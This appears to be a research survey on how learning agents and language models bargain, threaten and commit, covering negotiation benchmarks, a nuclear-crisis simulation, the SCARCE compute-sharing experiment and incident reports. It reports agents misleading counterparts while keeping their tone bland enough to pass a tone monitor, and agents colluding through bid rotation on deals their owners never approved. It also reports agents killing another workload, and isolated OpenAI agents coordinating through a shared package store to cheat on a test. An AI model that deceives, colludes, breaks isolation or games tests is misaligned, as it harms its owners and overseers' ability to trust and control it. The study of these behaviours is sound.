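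A harder test used a game in which no single-step agreement benefits both players. If they choose different actions, one gains 2 points and the other loses 1. If they choose the same action, both get 0. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, so that each gained 1 point every two steps. A and B could likewise take turns using a machine that only one of them can use at a time.

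One version of the method penalises an agent during training for proposing plans that would leave anyone worse off than they would be without an agreement. This version also worked in a game with up to 10 players, where the players agreed to more than 99 per cent of joint proposals. However, its agents no longer learn from their own reward alone, because the penalty makes them take account of the others' losses.

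The design also rules out the most dangerous kind of commitment, in which one agent binds itself unilaterally. A plan binds nobody unless everyone agrees to it, so A cannot commit itself to "60 hours or nothing", although it can keep proposing 60 hours and refuse everything else. The results therefore suggest that learners can make good use of a mutual commitment device, but they don't show what the same learners would do with a unilateral one.

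### Equal outcomes between equal agents

In all of the prisoner's dilemmas above, both players have the same options and payoffs, and mutual cooperation yields the largest total payoff, split equally. Learners that end up cooperating may therefore have found the efficient outcome without learning anything about fairness. In the GPU case, every agreement that uses all 100 hours is equally efficient, so efficiency alone cannot explain why learners would settle on 50–50.

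The units of reward can also make a split look fairer than it is. Suppose A enforces χ = 1, and the agents' owners have set the rewards so that A gets 1 point per hour and B gets 2. Equal gains in points then mean that A gains 40 hours and B gains 20, which results in a 60–40 split. Measured in hours, A is an extorter with χ = 2. An experimenter would not notice this if the two agents had identical payoffs. Nash's rule avoids the problem because the split it selects does not depend on the units.

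The negotiation game of Duque and colleagues is a partial exception, because the agents value the items differently in each round. But these differences are random and favour neither agent in the long run. A stricter test would give the agents a lasting difference. For example, if B could never use more than 60 hours, the three rules discussed earlier would give A 50, 56 or 60 hours. The test would also have to pair agents from separate training runs, since two agents that learned together may have settled on a convention that other agents don't share.

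## How language models bargain, threaten and commit in controlled games

In a negotiation experiment, a prompt gives an already trained language model a role, a limit and a goal. If the model refuses a low offer, most experiments cannot show whether the cause is its training, the wording of the prompt or both. They can measure how closely models follow the predictions of bargaining theory, and whether one model's threats change what another does.

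### When one side knows more

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models haggle over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a bar of soap. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, which left a gap to share. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two. If they ran out of rounds, they got nothing. Five models each played 320 games against copies of themselves. The table gives average shares of the gap, counting games without a deal as zero.

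| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

With full information, the models came close to the equal split that Nash's rule prescribes. They may not have reasoned their way to it, since a model biased toward midpoints would produce the same result.

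The results in the other two columns contradict the theory, which predicts that a seller who knows the buyer's limit should be able to hold out for a price just below it. In all five models, the side that knew less got more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, because the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it. If so, the opening demand got the uninformed side a better deal without any commitment behind it.

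In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents running Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty, 100 times in each condition. When only the seller received a summary of the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller worse than when neither side had this information. The seller identified the buyer's priorities early, as its written reasoning showed, and moved its offers towards them, but it did not reliably ask for anything in return. Instructing agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

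A threatener in Ellsberg's blackmail game needs to use knowledge of the other side's payoffs to make a well-judged demand, and these models lacked that skill.

Informed agents did try to mislead the other side. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even at their own expense, with 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements. These scores depend on GPT-5.2's judgment, and it was also one of the models tested. In one game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a lowest price about $1 above its real one.

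### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the gap and no reward for deception. They first trained one role at a time against an unchanged copy of the model. Trained buyers moved the average price in their favour by about 45 per cent of the gap, and trained sellers by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers.

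With the more effective method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer was accepting deals that left it worse off than no deal, which no responder in the ultimatum game should do. Some of the trained seller's success therefore came from the buyer's failure to refuse bad deals.

In a further experiment, one trained model played both buyer and seller. Although both sides had the same training, prices shifted towards the seller in most conditions. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the total gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the gap when information was unequal. The messages stayed bland and pleasant while the offers moved past the other side's limit, so anyone monitoring only the tone would have noticed little.

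The result seems to conflict with the experiments in which two extorters trained against each other and began to cooperate. This may be because those extorters played long repeated games and could respond to each other's behaviour, whereas the price negotiations were one-off games and the agents remembered nothing from one to the next. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one base model, with its written reasoning switched off, so the result may also be specific to that model.

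### Patience, delay and the choice of model

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a benchmark that, unlike Nash's rule, specifies how long an agreement should take. A buyer who knows the likely demand for a product bargains with a seller who does not, and they take turns proposing a quantity and a payment. The benchmark is the game's calculated perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side always makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs based on the other's offers.

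Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations. Before accounting for delay, they captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. This delay wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on how patient the parties were. The most capable models took longer than the weakest but found better contracts. The weakest also accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, whereas the most capable never did. The ability to recognise and refuse bad contracts, which the untrained Qwen buyer lacked, seems to improve with capability.

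Patience had the strongest influence on the division, as Rubinstein's model would suggest. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design could explain, and capability, the buyer's private information and the right to make the first offer together accounted for the rest. The first-mover effect was small, as the model predicts when the parties lose little by waiting.

Each agent's patience was a number in the prompt, so a company can tell its agent to bargain as though delay did not matter, even if delay hurts the company. This is Schelling's tactic of sending a representative under instructions. The choice of instructions substantially changed what the companies earned, although the best setting varied with the role and the model. In the experiment, both agents knew each other's stated patience, whereas real agents would first have to prove theirs.

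When the study's models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's. Two of the three families did not follow a norm of equal division, even though the average over all the models was 53.5 per cent. The study also paired models from different companies, which tests agents that did not learn together. In matches between the companies' best models, Google's took 67 per cent of the gains as buyer and 48 as seller, while Alibaba's kept only 27 per cent as seller.

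Conversation also affected the outcome. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent.

### Attack first or wait

These bargainers could hurt each other only by refusing a deal. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) let two agents attack or do nothing in each period. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent from best to worst, without assigning numbers: attacking an agent that does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games in each of four versions, 320 in all.

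| Version | Games ending in an attack | Average peaceful periods before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, known to last 10 periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents with public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

The results in the third row partly match backward induction, which predicts an attack in the first period when both agents know the game's length. Every game ended in an attack, but after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods.

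Some models seem to have held back from attacking just because they knew a conversation was about to start, or because they had to write something the other agent would read. The lower rate of conflict in the version with messages cannot be due mainly to reassuring messages from the other side, because agents sent each message together with their choice of action and the other side could read it only in later periods. Nearly all the attacks in that version came in the first period, before anyone had read anything.

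An attack ends the game, so neither agent can retaliate, and threats of punishment play no part. The experiment measures how readily models strike first when they distrust each other. Chupilkin is cautious about applying the results to states and presents the game as a way to probe theories of conflict.

### Cheap talk between small models

Game theorists call messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs cheap talk. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari studied it in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), using 19,200 pairs of agents that each played ten rounds. They used four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift, whose payoffs are ranked in the same order as Chicken's. In half the pairs, both agents sent a one-sentence message before every round, and each read the other's before acting.

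Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Communication also increased mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and raised average payoffs in all four games. In Snowdrift, both sides gave way more often on average when they could send messages, although an agent could have used its message to announce that it would never give way, as a committed driver in Chicken would.

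Much of the improvement came from agents no longer switching action every round. Without messages, more than nine in ten of the agents run on one model, Qwen 2.5, did this, even in a game where one action is better whatever the other player does. Lorè and colleagues rule out tit-for-tat as the explanation because the two agents usually switched in step. An agent that alternates regardless of its opponent cannot be deterred, so these results are better evidence of how text makes small models act more consistently than of how models respond to threats.

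The story around the game also mattered. Lorè and colleagues presented each game in six settings, such as business or international relations, without changing the payoffs. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five, most of which had settings about friends or teams.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

Threats are central to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In its 21 games, known as Project Kahn, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides publicly signalled an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the signal. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react to the other's signal until the next turn.

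Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, and after 18 per cent of the moves at or above the battlefield use of nuclear weapons. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would act. These figures do not isolate the effect of a threat, because nobody knows how often opponents would have de-escalated without one.

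No model in any of the games chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing, though models sometimes fought less hard. When haggling over a bag of rice, the same kind of model drifts towards a stranger's opening price, but in these games it would not make even a symbolic concession to avoid a nuclear war. Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the set-up discouraged concessions. The instructions for some scenarios included a warning that backing down could set off a string of defections, one side's leader had a profile that called for taking risks, and every game had a winner.

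Models differed in how closely their actions matched their signals. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than its signal 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records but failed to adjust. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably signalled restraint and then showed it, so its opponents rated it highly credible. They concluded that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Its credibility did not help it, just as B would not benefit from being known to accept anything above 20 hours.

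GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games that had a deadline. In one of them, it signalled a sharp escalation but held back. On the next turn it chose a large nuclear campaign, while Gemini, citing GPT-5.2's record of saying one thing and doing another, predicted a conventional attack. A random accident, which the simulation sometimes added to a move, then turned the campaign into all-out war. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain the change in behaviour.

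He also argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, each rating the other highly credible, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally high ratings played all 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How far the results travel

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with varied results. When it played against itself, the buyer got 53 per cent of the gains in the haggling game with full information and about 38 per cent in the supply-chain game. In the crisis simulation, it was timid in some scenarios and ruthless in others. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the variation is a reason not to infer from any one result how tough a bargainer GPT-5.2 is in general.

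Models may also respond differently to the same rules. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 auctions with each of two models, under rules that make it best for bidders to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so every time and the other only once, although the second usually came close and the item always went to the right bidder. An operator who designs a fair procedure for dividing GPU hours therefore cannot assume that agents will use it as theory predicts.

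Controlled games work best when they change one thing and hold the prompt fixed. Chupilkin can be fairly confident that announcing the number of periods made his models attack more, because his two-agent games were otherwise the same. It is less clear how those models would treat a real rival, because losing a simulated crisis has no consequences for a model or its owner, and a model may recognise that it is in a test. *Stated values, revealed habits*, a forum post on measuring AI values, warns that test results stop predicting behaviour once models can tell tests from real use, and mentions reports that more capable models recognise tests more often. In games like these, recognising the test could make a model more restrained, because an evaluator may be watching, or more willing to launch missiles, because they are imaginary.

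### Testing for rash commitments

In all of these games, an agent could abandon an announced position in the next round and had no way to bind itself, so the games cannot show whether a model would join a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test for this more directly, to find out when models endorse commitments that would rule out a later safe Pareto improvement.

Suppose B's owner asks a model whether to bind B irrevocably to 60 hours. The Center's plan covers several ways in which the answer could go wrong:

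- The model recommends a commitment that unwisely closes off better options, even if the owner asked for it.
- It fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable.
- It misunderstands what such a scheme is, or rejects it because of a plain error about the other side's incentives.
- It treats a question that experts still dispute as settled.
- It commits without looking for relevant information, although it has the time and tools to do so.

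This plan deliberately targets only unambiguous failures, because training models to avoid commitments in general could also delay the commitments that safe Pareto improvements depend on. A model that declines a scheme for a legitimate reason has not failed, and neither has one that makes a firm demand after considering the alternatives. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, offers only a "rough sense" of how to tell such cases from failures.

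The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes the first tests of models' willingness to make such commitments as initial work and says very limited capacity is holding back progress. The Center plans to move from conversations to negotiations between agents that can delegate to subagents, and then to environments such as Project Kahn. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. They expect clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and they are unsure how much they can learn about later models from the behaviour of current ones.

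## Agents competing for real compute: an experiment and incident reports

In the games described so far, bargaining was the whole task and the experimenters set the payoffs. Agents that share a real machine bargain because they need it for other work. Kumar and colleagues built SCARCE, published in October 2026, to study language models in this situation. Its agents write software and must negotiate with one another for every minute of time to run it.

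### How agents get time on the machine

Each of five agents receives a compiled program with its documentation and must write new source code that reproduces the program's behaviour. Decompiling is forbidden, so an agent can find out what the program does only by running it. The agent must also compile and test its own code. The agents do all of this on one shared machine, which serves one agent at a time. The best model on the public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5 per cent of these tasks.

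In the base setting, each agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and a run consists of up to four tasks. Unspent credits do not carry over. An agent that wants machine time goes through four steps:

1. **Declaration.** The agent states which place in the queue it wants, how many seconds it needs (at most 300) and how many credits it bids. It also gives its reasons.
2. **Private messages.** It may write to another agent to propose a trade or a common ranking.
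3. **Ballot.** Each agent ranks all the competing requests.
4. **Schedule.** The scheduler turns the ballots into an order. Each agent pays its own bid when its turn begins, whatever place it got, and if it finishes early the next agent starts at once.

The deadline clock stops while the agents negotiate but runs while they wait in the queue. When negotiation counted towards the deadline, agents sometimes avoided negotiating and let the scheduler use its default order. The prompts tell agents to rank requests mainly by bid and to keep their remaining time and credits secret.

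### Promises, coalitions and reputations

Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 trajectories (records of what the agents did and wrote) from eight models. They defined 21 kinds of behaviour and had three language models judge which appeared in each round of negotiation. The table gives the percentage of rounds with each behaviour during one task.

| Model | Reciprocity | Forming a coalition | Loyalty to a coalition | Reputation | Exclusion | Shortest job first |
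|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 30 | 2 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Reciprocity means conceding now in return for a later favour. A coalition is an explicit arrangement between agents for future rounds, and exclusion means its members favour one another over an outsider with a similar request. Only the four most recent frontier models made much use of these strategies. Older and smaller models mostly relied on ordinary scheduling conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna more time to reason made its strategies more varied, but it still built no coalitions or reputations.

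One of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models tested. Labelling error is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 27 and 0 per cent, but it could explain the differences in exclusion between models. Price came up in nearly every discussion because the prompts made bids the main criterion. The table therefore shows what the agents added to the auction, but gives little evidence of how they would have divided the machine if left to choose a method.

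Nothing in SCARCE enforces a promise, yet agents sometimes gave up an advantage to keep one. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". An agent known to keep its word even when it loses by doing so can make credible promises without a contract or a program that others can read.

Two other exchanges make the promises look less firm. In a run with GLM-5.3, two agents each bid 350 credits for 240 seconds at the front of the queue. One had promised to back the other at their next tie, and it put the other first, citing the promise, but in the same round it also sent a message asking the other to go second. In the other exchange, an agent voted as it had promised for the sake of its reputation, while expecting the combined ballots to put it third anyway, and called this "slightly sneaky but honest".

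Such deals can work against the people who set up the auction. Kumar and colleagues liken two agents' agreement to take turns at the front to bid rotation, a form of collusion in which bidders who should be competing take turns winning. An agent may also give up a better place to honour a deal that its owner never approved. Unlike Schelling's negotiator, who gained strength from instructions written by someone else, these agents write some of their own commitments, and their owners bear the losses.

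### When agents disagree about the rule

Bids often tied, so the agents needed other ways to settle the order. A group of Kimi K3 agents applied tie-breakers in a fixed order: the shorter window, then less time left, then the more senior request. They were also wary of self-serving arguments. One agent declined to go first because only seniority, the weakest rule on the list, favored it.

In a later round, the first two tie-breakers favoured different agents. Agents 66 and 67, named after their task numbers, had each bid 1,000 credits. Agent 66 wanted 150 seconds and had 152 left before its deadline. Agent 67 wanted 120 seconds and had about 225 left. The first tie-breaker favoured agent 67 because it had asked for the shorter window.

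Agent 66 argued that it should go first because the two agents would then use more seconds in total. If it went first, it could use its 150 seconds and agent 67 could still use 75, for a total of 225. If agent 67 went first, it would use 120 seconds and leave agent 66 only 32, for a total of 152. Agent 67 replied that agent 66 had won an earlier tie against it under the same rule, and could not drop the rule now that it was a disadvantage. Two other agents sided with agent 67.

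As in the dispute between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each agent appealed to a defensible standard that happened to favour it. The agents lost about 73 seconds of usable machine time in this round by following precedent. But the precedent may have been worth that loss, because a rule can't settle disputes if agents can reopen it whenever it goes against them. These agents had an advantage over A and B, because other agents could vote on the question.

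### What memory contributes

With memory of earlier rounds, GLM-5.3 agents showed reciprocity in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent. Loyalty and reputation each appeared in 6 per cent. Without memory, all four figures fell to zero. This fits the theory of repeated games, since an agent can't expect a favour to be returned if nobody will remember it.

The prompts account for part of the contrast, though. In them, Kumar and colleagues forbid agents with no history to claim, or act as though, anyone said anything in an earlier round, and advise agents with a history to study what persuades the others. The agents came up with promises about future rounds themselves, but Kumar and colleagues instructed the model that condenses old rounds to keep those promises almost word for word, along with any rule for breaking ties.

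The arrangements often broke down anyway. As a run went on, agents bid more and made fewer deals. Between the first and last quarter of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3.

Cooperation may have failed here partly because of how the agents reviewed their work. After each task, every agent received a report on its own performance, which had to list the strategies that had not led to a finished task and warn against using them again. No agent of any model finished its first task, so every strategy counted as a failure, including the deals. One GLM-5.2 agent told another that both their reports attributed their missed deadlines to rotation deals and late places. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this design may explain some of the decline.

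### Richer agents and urgent agents

In one test, a single agent started each task with 1,500 credits and the others with 1,000. The table shows how often the richer agent won the front place in the rounds it took part in, and what it bid on average.

| Richer agent's remaining credits | GLM-5.3: wins | GLM-5.3: average bid | GPT-5.6 Luna: wins | GPT-5.6 Luna: average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | 45% | 472 | 84% | 1,136 |
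| One-third to two-thirds | 25% | 239 | 33% | 300 |
| Less than one-third | 11% | 81 | 53% | 176 |
| All rounds | 34% | 342 | 73% | 842 |

With GLM-5.3, the richer agent spent heavily at the start of a task and then fell behind. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it still won more than half of its rounds when it had little left. Its 33 per cent win rate when it had a middling amount left is based on only three rounds. So the GLM-5.3 result does not show that a wealth advantage wears off among agents in general. In both models, bids were also higher from the first task to the last when budgets were unequal, possibly because the other agents tried to keep up.

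In another test with GLM-5.3, the agents had different deadlines, from 10 to 25 minutes. In Rubinstein's model, the less patient party settles for a smaller share. At first the agents with less time instead bid more to go early, averaging 101 credits against 46 for the others in the first task and 131 against 39 in the second. In the third task they bid less, averaging 70 against 225. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to step aside when they could no longer finish. One agent with no usable time left bid nothing.

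That reading depends heavily on the third task. In the fourth, the urgent agents bid 219, more than in any earlier task and only slightly less than the others' 236. Most of the tests that varied memory, money or time used only GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Luna or both, and these two models handled money so differently that results from either may not apply to other models.

### The missing threats

None of the 21 categories is a threat. Among the exchanges that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, two kinds come closest.

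The first is the ultimatum over a deadline. A GLM-5.2 agent had about 116 seconds left, needed 110, and said its task would end unless it went first. The others let it go first, although it had bid 90 credits and another agent had bid 300. By Elhauge's test this was a warning, because the agent would have run out of time unless it went first, whether or not it said so. The harm would also have been to the agent itself.

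However, an agent could contrive a similar statement, since agents choose how much time to request. In another round, a GLM-5.2 agent with 175.7 seconds left asked for 175, so it would have missed its deadline in any place but the first. The highest bidder gave way to it. A rival with the same bid needed only 90 seconds, but it too would have missed its deadline in any later place. Nothing suggests that the first agent asked for a long window to put pressure on the others. An agent that did so would be using Schelling's tactic of leaving the other side with the last chance to prevent a bad outcome. The others could not have checked its claim either. The prompts told agents to keep their remaining time secret, but several disclosed it anyway.

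Freezing a ballot also looks like a tactic from Schelling. Two Kimi K3 agents each switched to the order that the other had proposed, so they still disagreed. To end the mix-up, one of them announced that it would not change its ballot again that round under any circumstances. This was a unilateral commitment, though only a verbal one. It could not get the agent a better result, because one of the two requests was for zero seconds and both orders gave the same outcome.

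The absence of threats is too weak as evidence to conclude that these models are not inclined to make them. The researchers began with more than 30 categories and dropped those with too little evidence, so a few threats could have gone uncounted. More importantly, SCARCE gives agents little to threaten with. They cannot stop one another's jobs, and an agent that rejects the proposed order can be outvoted while the machine keeps running. In contrast, either A or B can waste 60 hours by refusing.

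An agent in SCARCE could still threaten to rank another last or to hold on to unused time. A promise of mutual support also implies a threat to end that support if the other side breaks the deal. Kumar and colleagues leave the question of whether agents punish those who break deals to later work. Their results show that some recent models make promises, and sometimes keep them, where threats would achieve little. The same models might act differently if they could flood the queue.

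Agents can also do harm without threatening anyone. When members of a coalition put one another first, outsiders get later places, even if the coalition never sends them a message. The researchers do not yet know how much harm this does, because they have not compared the agents' arrangements with a central scheduler or tested groups that mix different models. They suspect that users of cheaper models could lose out if frontier agents form coalitions that other agents cannot join.

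### Bandwidth and processors in mobile networks

An agreement between agents also depends on what the operator does if they fail to reach one. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) models two agents in a mobile network. One sets the radio bandwidth and tries to save energy, while the other sets the processor speed at a nearby computing site and tries to keep delays short. More bandwidth and a faster processor both reduce delay, so the agents have to agree on a combination under which the delay rarely exceeds a limit of 10 milliseconds. If they fail to agree, the network uses the maximum bandwidth and processor speed.

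This fallback leaves the agents with nothing to bargain over, although it seems the obvious disagreement point. The maximum of both gives the shortest possible delay, so the agent that cares about delay cannot gain from any agreement. The same would happen on the cluster if the scheduler gave B all 100 hours whenever talks failed.

According to Chergui and colleagues, the bargaining solution then becomes the same as the allocation a central planner would choose to save energy, which is 13.4 megahertz of bandwidth and a processor speed of 36.2 gigahertz. They therefore use a different disagreement point, at which both agents' payoffs are zero. With this change, Nash's rule selects 17.6 megahertz and 45 gigahertz.

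The repair makes the mathematics work, but the agents would not actually get zero if their talks failed. An agent that cared only about delay and knew the real fallback would reject every proposal and wait for the maximum. The calculated solution can serve as a standard of fairness, but it does not predict what such an agent would accept. To give both agents a reason to bargain, the operator would have to change the fallback.

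The simulations compare how close different kinds of memory bring the agents to the calculated solution. Chergui and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed procedure, so the results don't show how language models bargain. Their list of ways talks can fail is more useful here. An agent may declare an impasse, the rounds may run out, or a message may be too badly formatted for the system to read. A badly formatted message could easily be mistaken for a refusal. This problem came up in SCARCE too, when a Claude Opus 5 agent concluded that another agent's blank declaration was almost certainly a formatting error.

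A large demand can be equally hard to interpret. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, two agents divided 100 megahertz of bandwidth and 100 gigahertz of processor capacity in 200 simulated negotiations. A small language model proposed each division, and an algorithm then adjusted it. The service with the stricter delay limit exceeded it 11 times when the agents judged their needs by average delay, but never when they prepared for the worst cases. The cautious agents kept more capacity, and their energy savings fell from 26–30 per cent to mostly 2–15 per cent.

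An agent that saw only its counterpart's demands could mistake this caution for greed. If B needs 50 hours in a bad week and 40 in a normal one, it may hold out for 50 to guard against a bad week. The simulation does not test how agents handle such a misunderstanding. Capacity was also probably not very scarce in it. By the figures given, the bandwidth could carry at least 500 megabits per second, while the two services together normally needed 130.

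### Reports from working systems

Kumar and colleagues mention two reports of agents that handled shared machines badly. The software company Cursor, which had hundreds of agents work on one codebase for weeks, found that they held locks for too long. A lock reserves a shared resource for one user at a time. The other report describes a test, the benchmark ClashBench, in which agents killed another workload to free a resource.

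Neither act is a threat, because neither depends on what anyone else does. An agent that kills a job takes the machine without bargaining, but doing so may affect later bargaining. If A has killed B's jobs before, B may settle for less without A saying anything, much as a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can threaten through its pattern of play alone. A lock held too long could have the same effect, even if the agent just forgot to release it. If agents already do things like this, A's plan to flood the queue is plausible.

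The best-documented case of agents organising themselves around shared resources happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

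Kumar and colleagues, citing this investigation, write that the agents invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage what they shared, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026), a blog post about the incident, explains that HOLD froze a shared resource, VETO blocked a decision, and "owner" marked the agent in charge. The agents also copied useful habits from one another. One created a folder under its own name where others could leave replies, and its neighbours did the same within minutes.

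A HOLD is like a lock, but it is only a word on a message board and works only if other agents respect it. A VETO could be more powerful because it lets one agent stop a joint decision. A and B can each do this, but the agents in SCARCE cannot. An agent with that power could demand something in return for not using it, though Kumar and colleagues do not mention any agent doing so.

The agents also had less to fight over than A and B. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes them as using the board to help each other cheat on a test. The incident is good evidence that agents can invent conventions and hold one another to them without instructions, but much weaker evidence of how they would divide something each wanted for itself.

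Kumar and colleagues point out that reconstructing an incident cannot establish when such arrangements form, what sustains them or how they affect access to resources. An investigator may find that agents respected a HOLD, but not what they would have done without one. To learn that, someone would have to run the same agents with and without the message board, as the SCARCE experiments did with memory. Incident reports are also a poor guide to how common these incidents are, since investigators look at runs in which something went wrong and rarely at the many in which agents may have shared a machine peacefully.

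Motives are even harder to determine. An agent that presses another to keep a promise may care about the promise or may just need the other agent's work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones for the motives behind them.

Outsiders also depend on what a company lets them see. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But the newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI gave the researchers access voluntarily and was not required to publish so much detail.

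## Whether a learned fair demand is coercion

Suppose B learned in training to reject every offer under 50 hours, and A learned from B's refusals to offer 50. Game theory can explain why the refusals work, but it can't settle whether B has coerced A. Philosophers have debated the conditions for coercion since the late 1960s, mostly with people in mind, and B's refusals count as coercion under some of their accounts but not others.

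### Nozick's conditions and the choice of baseline

In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick listed the conditions under which one party, P, coerces another, Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies them to six:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing something.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to the act in a way that makes it less attractive to Q than not acting.
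4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do the act.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make P's response less likely.

Here the act is offering less than 50 hours. Four of the conditions are easy to check. B's refusals show A what follows a low offer, and a refused offer of 40 leaves A with 20 hours instead of 60. A has seen enough refusals to expect further ones, and it now offers 50. The other two concern B's aim and A's reason, which are harder to identify in learning agents. A may offer 50 only because its updates have made lower offers rare, without reasoning about what B would do.

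Even if B and A meet all six conditions, their case may not be coercion, because the conditions also fit ordinary sales. A baker who will not sell a loaf for less than $4, for example, also keeps customers from offering less. The Encyclopedia notes that "your money or your life" is robbery when a gunman says it, but could be a life-saving offer from a drug company. Most philosophers tell threats from offers by asking whether the outcome the target likes less is worse than a baseline, their word for the default. A woman who is hurt for keeping her purse is worse off than normal, but a customer who declines to buy a holiday is not.

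Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what the target can predict or what morality requires. In his best-known example, an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him one beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick proposed using the one the target prefers.

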